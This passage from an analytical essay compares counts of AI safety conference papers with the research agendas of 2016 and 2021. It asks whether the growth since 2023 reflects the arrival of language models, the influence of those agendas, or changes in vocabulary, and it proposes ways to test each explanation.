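The totals leave out a lot of research on the subjects in the 2021 agenda. The AI safety class has only 66 papers from 2019 to 2021, though thousands of papers on adversarial examples appeared across all venues in that period. Many of those at the three conferences must have gone into another class, probably reliability. Each paper could have only one class, so a paper on a method like group DRO had to count as safety, reliability or fairness, even if it fit more than one. The team's summary gives yearly totals only for safety, so it doesn't show whether fairness research grew faster or more slowly. The count also excludes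 workshop papers, preprints and company reports, where much safety research appears.

### The 2021 headings, matched

The 17 categories don't follow the 2021 agenda, but most roughly match one of its headings as Hendrycks and Mazeika extended them in 2022. The table shows these matches.

| Heading | Closest categories | Papers | No match possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial robustness, red-teaming | 584 | Rare events without an attacker |
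| Monitoring | Interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, monitoring | 765 | Anomaly detection, calibration, backdoors |
| Alignment | Alignment training, scalable oversight, scheming and deception | 655 | Machine ethics, avoiding excess power |
| Systemic safety | Multi-agent safety | 45 | Cyberdefence, forecasting and decision-making |
| None | Safeguards and seven small categories | 279 | |

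Where no match is possible, the true number of papers isn't zero. *MoReBench* appeared at ICLR in 2026, so the data include at least one paper on machine ethics. Calibration probably falls under reliability, and papers on backdoors may be under adversarial robustness. Researchers often publish work on cyberdefence at security conferences, which the team did not cover. The low figure for systemic safety is therefore partly a result of which conferences the team covered and how it labelled papers.

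Monitoring ranks first only because it includes interpretability, without which it would have 108 papers. The 2016 agenda is a worse description of what people later published. Only one of its five problems, scalable oversight, has its own category, although some papers on reward hacking or distribution shift may be under other names.

About 95% of the safety papers date from 2023 or later, so they show fairly well what researchers worked on after Hendrycks and Mazeika rated the problems for neglectedness in 2022. Hendrycks and Mazeika gave the lowest mark to resisting attacks and transparency because others were already working on them, and the closest categories are now among the largest. Hendrycks had described robustness to attack as well known in ML, but moral decision-making and avoiding excess power as "extremely neglected", and neither of these two neglected problems has its own category.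 Among the other problems with the top mark, honesty partly matches scheming and deception (34 papers), and cooperation between AI systems partly matches multi-agent safety (45).

Researchers mostly stayed away from the areas that Hendrycks and Mazeika had rated as highly neglected. The two had hoped for the opposite, since they rated neglectedness to show where extra effort would matter most. The comparison is unfair to them in one respect, because research on deception started from almost nothing and 34 papers is a large increase.

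Researchers also published 621 papers, more than a quarter of the total, on alignment training and scalable oversight, neither of which was among the twelve rated problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika had warned that training on people's preferences makes models more capable in general, which commercial developers have little reason to avoid.

### Agendas or language models

The timing suggests that the growth since 2023 came from researchers having language models to study, rather than from the research directions proposed in the agendas. Safety's share of conference papers rose from 0.7% to 1.5% in the two years after the 2021 agenda, then nearly tripled in 2024. The 2024 conferences were the first for which all authors had most of a year to study ChatGPT before submitting.

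But the open letter on pausing AI, the Bletchley summit and the National Science Foundation's safety grants also came in 2023, and students who took the Center for AI Safety's course in 2022 may have needed a year or more to publish. Any of these could have contributed to the jump.

Language models can't explain the earlier growth, because ETO's broad count had already quadrupled by 2022 and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year. Toner and Acharya found almost no papers in their robustness clusters before 2014, slow growth from about 2015 and a steep rise from about 2017. The two most-cited works in those clusters were papers on adversarial examples that predate the 2016 agenda, which suggests that the agenda was not the main cause of the rise, despite its timing. One, by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, reported the original discovery, and the other proposed an explanation for it.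 Researchers had a surprising result that they could reproduce on an ordinary computer, and a clear way to measure progress.

The 2016 agenda was in a different part of the map, in a cluster of 1,268 papers on the future of AI. It was the second most-cited work there, after Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and ahead of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Amodei and colleagues had tried to keep superintelligence out of their agenda, but its citations tied it most closely to the literature on that subject. Its placement is evidence against the idea that the agenda founded robustness research, but it is not conclusive, because an agenda about five problems may have readers in many clusters but can be placed in only one.

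European researchers were a close second to Americans in interpretability, though not in robustness. Toner and Acharya suggest that the European Union's 2016 data protection law may be one reason, since it seemed to give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Critch had expected research to respond to governance demands of this kind. Toner and Acharya's suggestion is still a guess, because they did not compare Europe before and after the law with a place that had no such law.

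Some of the growth may reflect a change in vocabulary. From about 2017 to 2021, the share of papers in the cluster on adversarial attacks that used one of Toney and Probasco's 13 terms rose from 25% to 57%. In the cluster on explaining models, it rose from 42% to 63%. The subjects may have changed a little, but researchers probably also learned to describe the same kind of work as a contribution to trust or security. Such a change would affect the results of a language model given only titles and abstracts. The conference team could test for this by deleting words such as "safety" and "alignment" from every abstract and classifying the papers again.

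The agendas may have influenced the field's vocabulary. In *ML Safety Social*, Tamirisa and Bharathi invited researchers to a social event at ICLR in 2025, using the 2021 agenda's name for the field, and reported that 150 to 300 people had come to similar events at earlier conferences. They listed interpretability, adversarial robustness and alignment as problems, but none of the agenda's less familiar topics, which had spread less widely than the name.

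The small role of safety organisations fits either explanation. Most new papers would come from researchers with no connection to those organisations whether language models drew people to the subject or the agendas persuaded outsiders, as intended. The compiler of the Claude database gives a third reason, arguing that most safety papers come from academics who want citations and jobs rather than a lower risk of catastrophe. This is an impression from reading summaries, and it is weak evidence about the papers' quality, since a researcher who wants a job can still find a real flaw in a model. But academics with those motives might write about whatever subject is popular.

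The two explanations are also hard to separate because the agendas helped produce the language models. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with a method that came out of work on scalable oversight. Some of the 457 papers on alignment training may therefore exist indirectly because of the 2016 agenda, even if they don't cite it.

Better evidence is possible. Someone could start by separating the conference papers about language models from the rest. Suppose that 15% of papers on language models and 1% of other papers are about safety, and that neither figure ever changes. If language models grew from 4% of all papers to 52%, safety's share would rise from

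0.04 × 15% + 0.96 × 1% ≈ 1.6%

to

0.52 × 15% + 0.48 × 1% ≈ 8.3%.

That is close to the actual rise between 2023 and 2026, even though nobody in this example became more interested in safety. The percentages are invented, but researchers could measure the real ones from the same 55,794 papers. If safety's share also rose among papers on robots and image classifiers, language models could not be the whole explanation.

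Citations would help too, if someone checked how authors use them. A paper that cites the 2021 agenda in its first sentence, in a list with ten others, may only be following convention, while the agenda had more influence on a paper that reports an experiment it proposed, such as the contest over backdoors. Researchers could also compare problems that the agenda named with similar ones that it didn't, before and after 2021, though Hendrycks and colleagues may have chosen some problems because they expected research on them to grow.

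Grants offer a cleaner test, because a few of the proposals that the National Science Foundation rejected for its safety programme were probably almost as good as the ones it funded. If those rejected applicants went on to publish as much about safety as the funded ones, the money made little difference to what they studied. If they returned to other subjects, the funding changed the direction of research, and the next question would be how much the agendas influenced the call for proposals.
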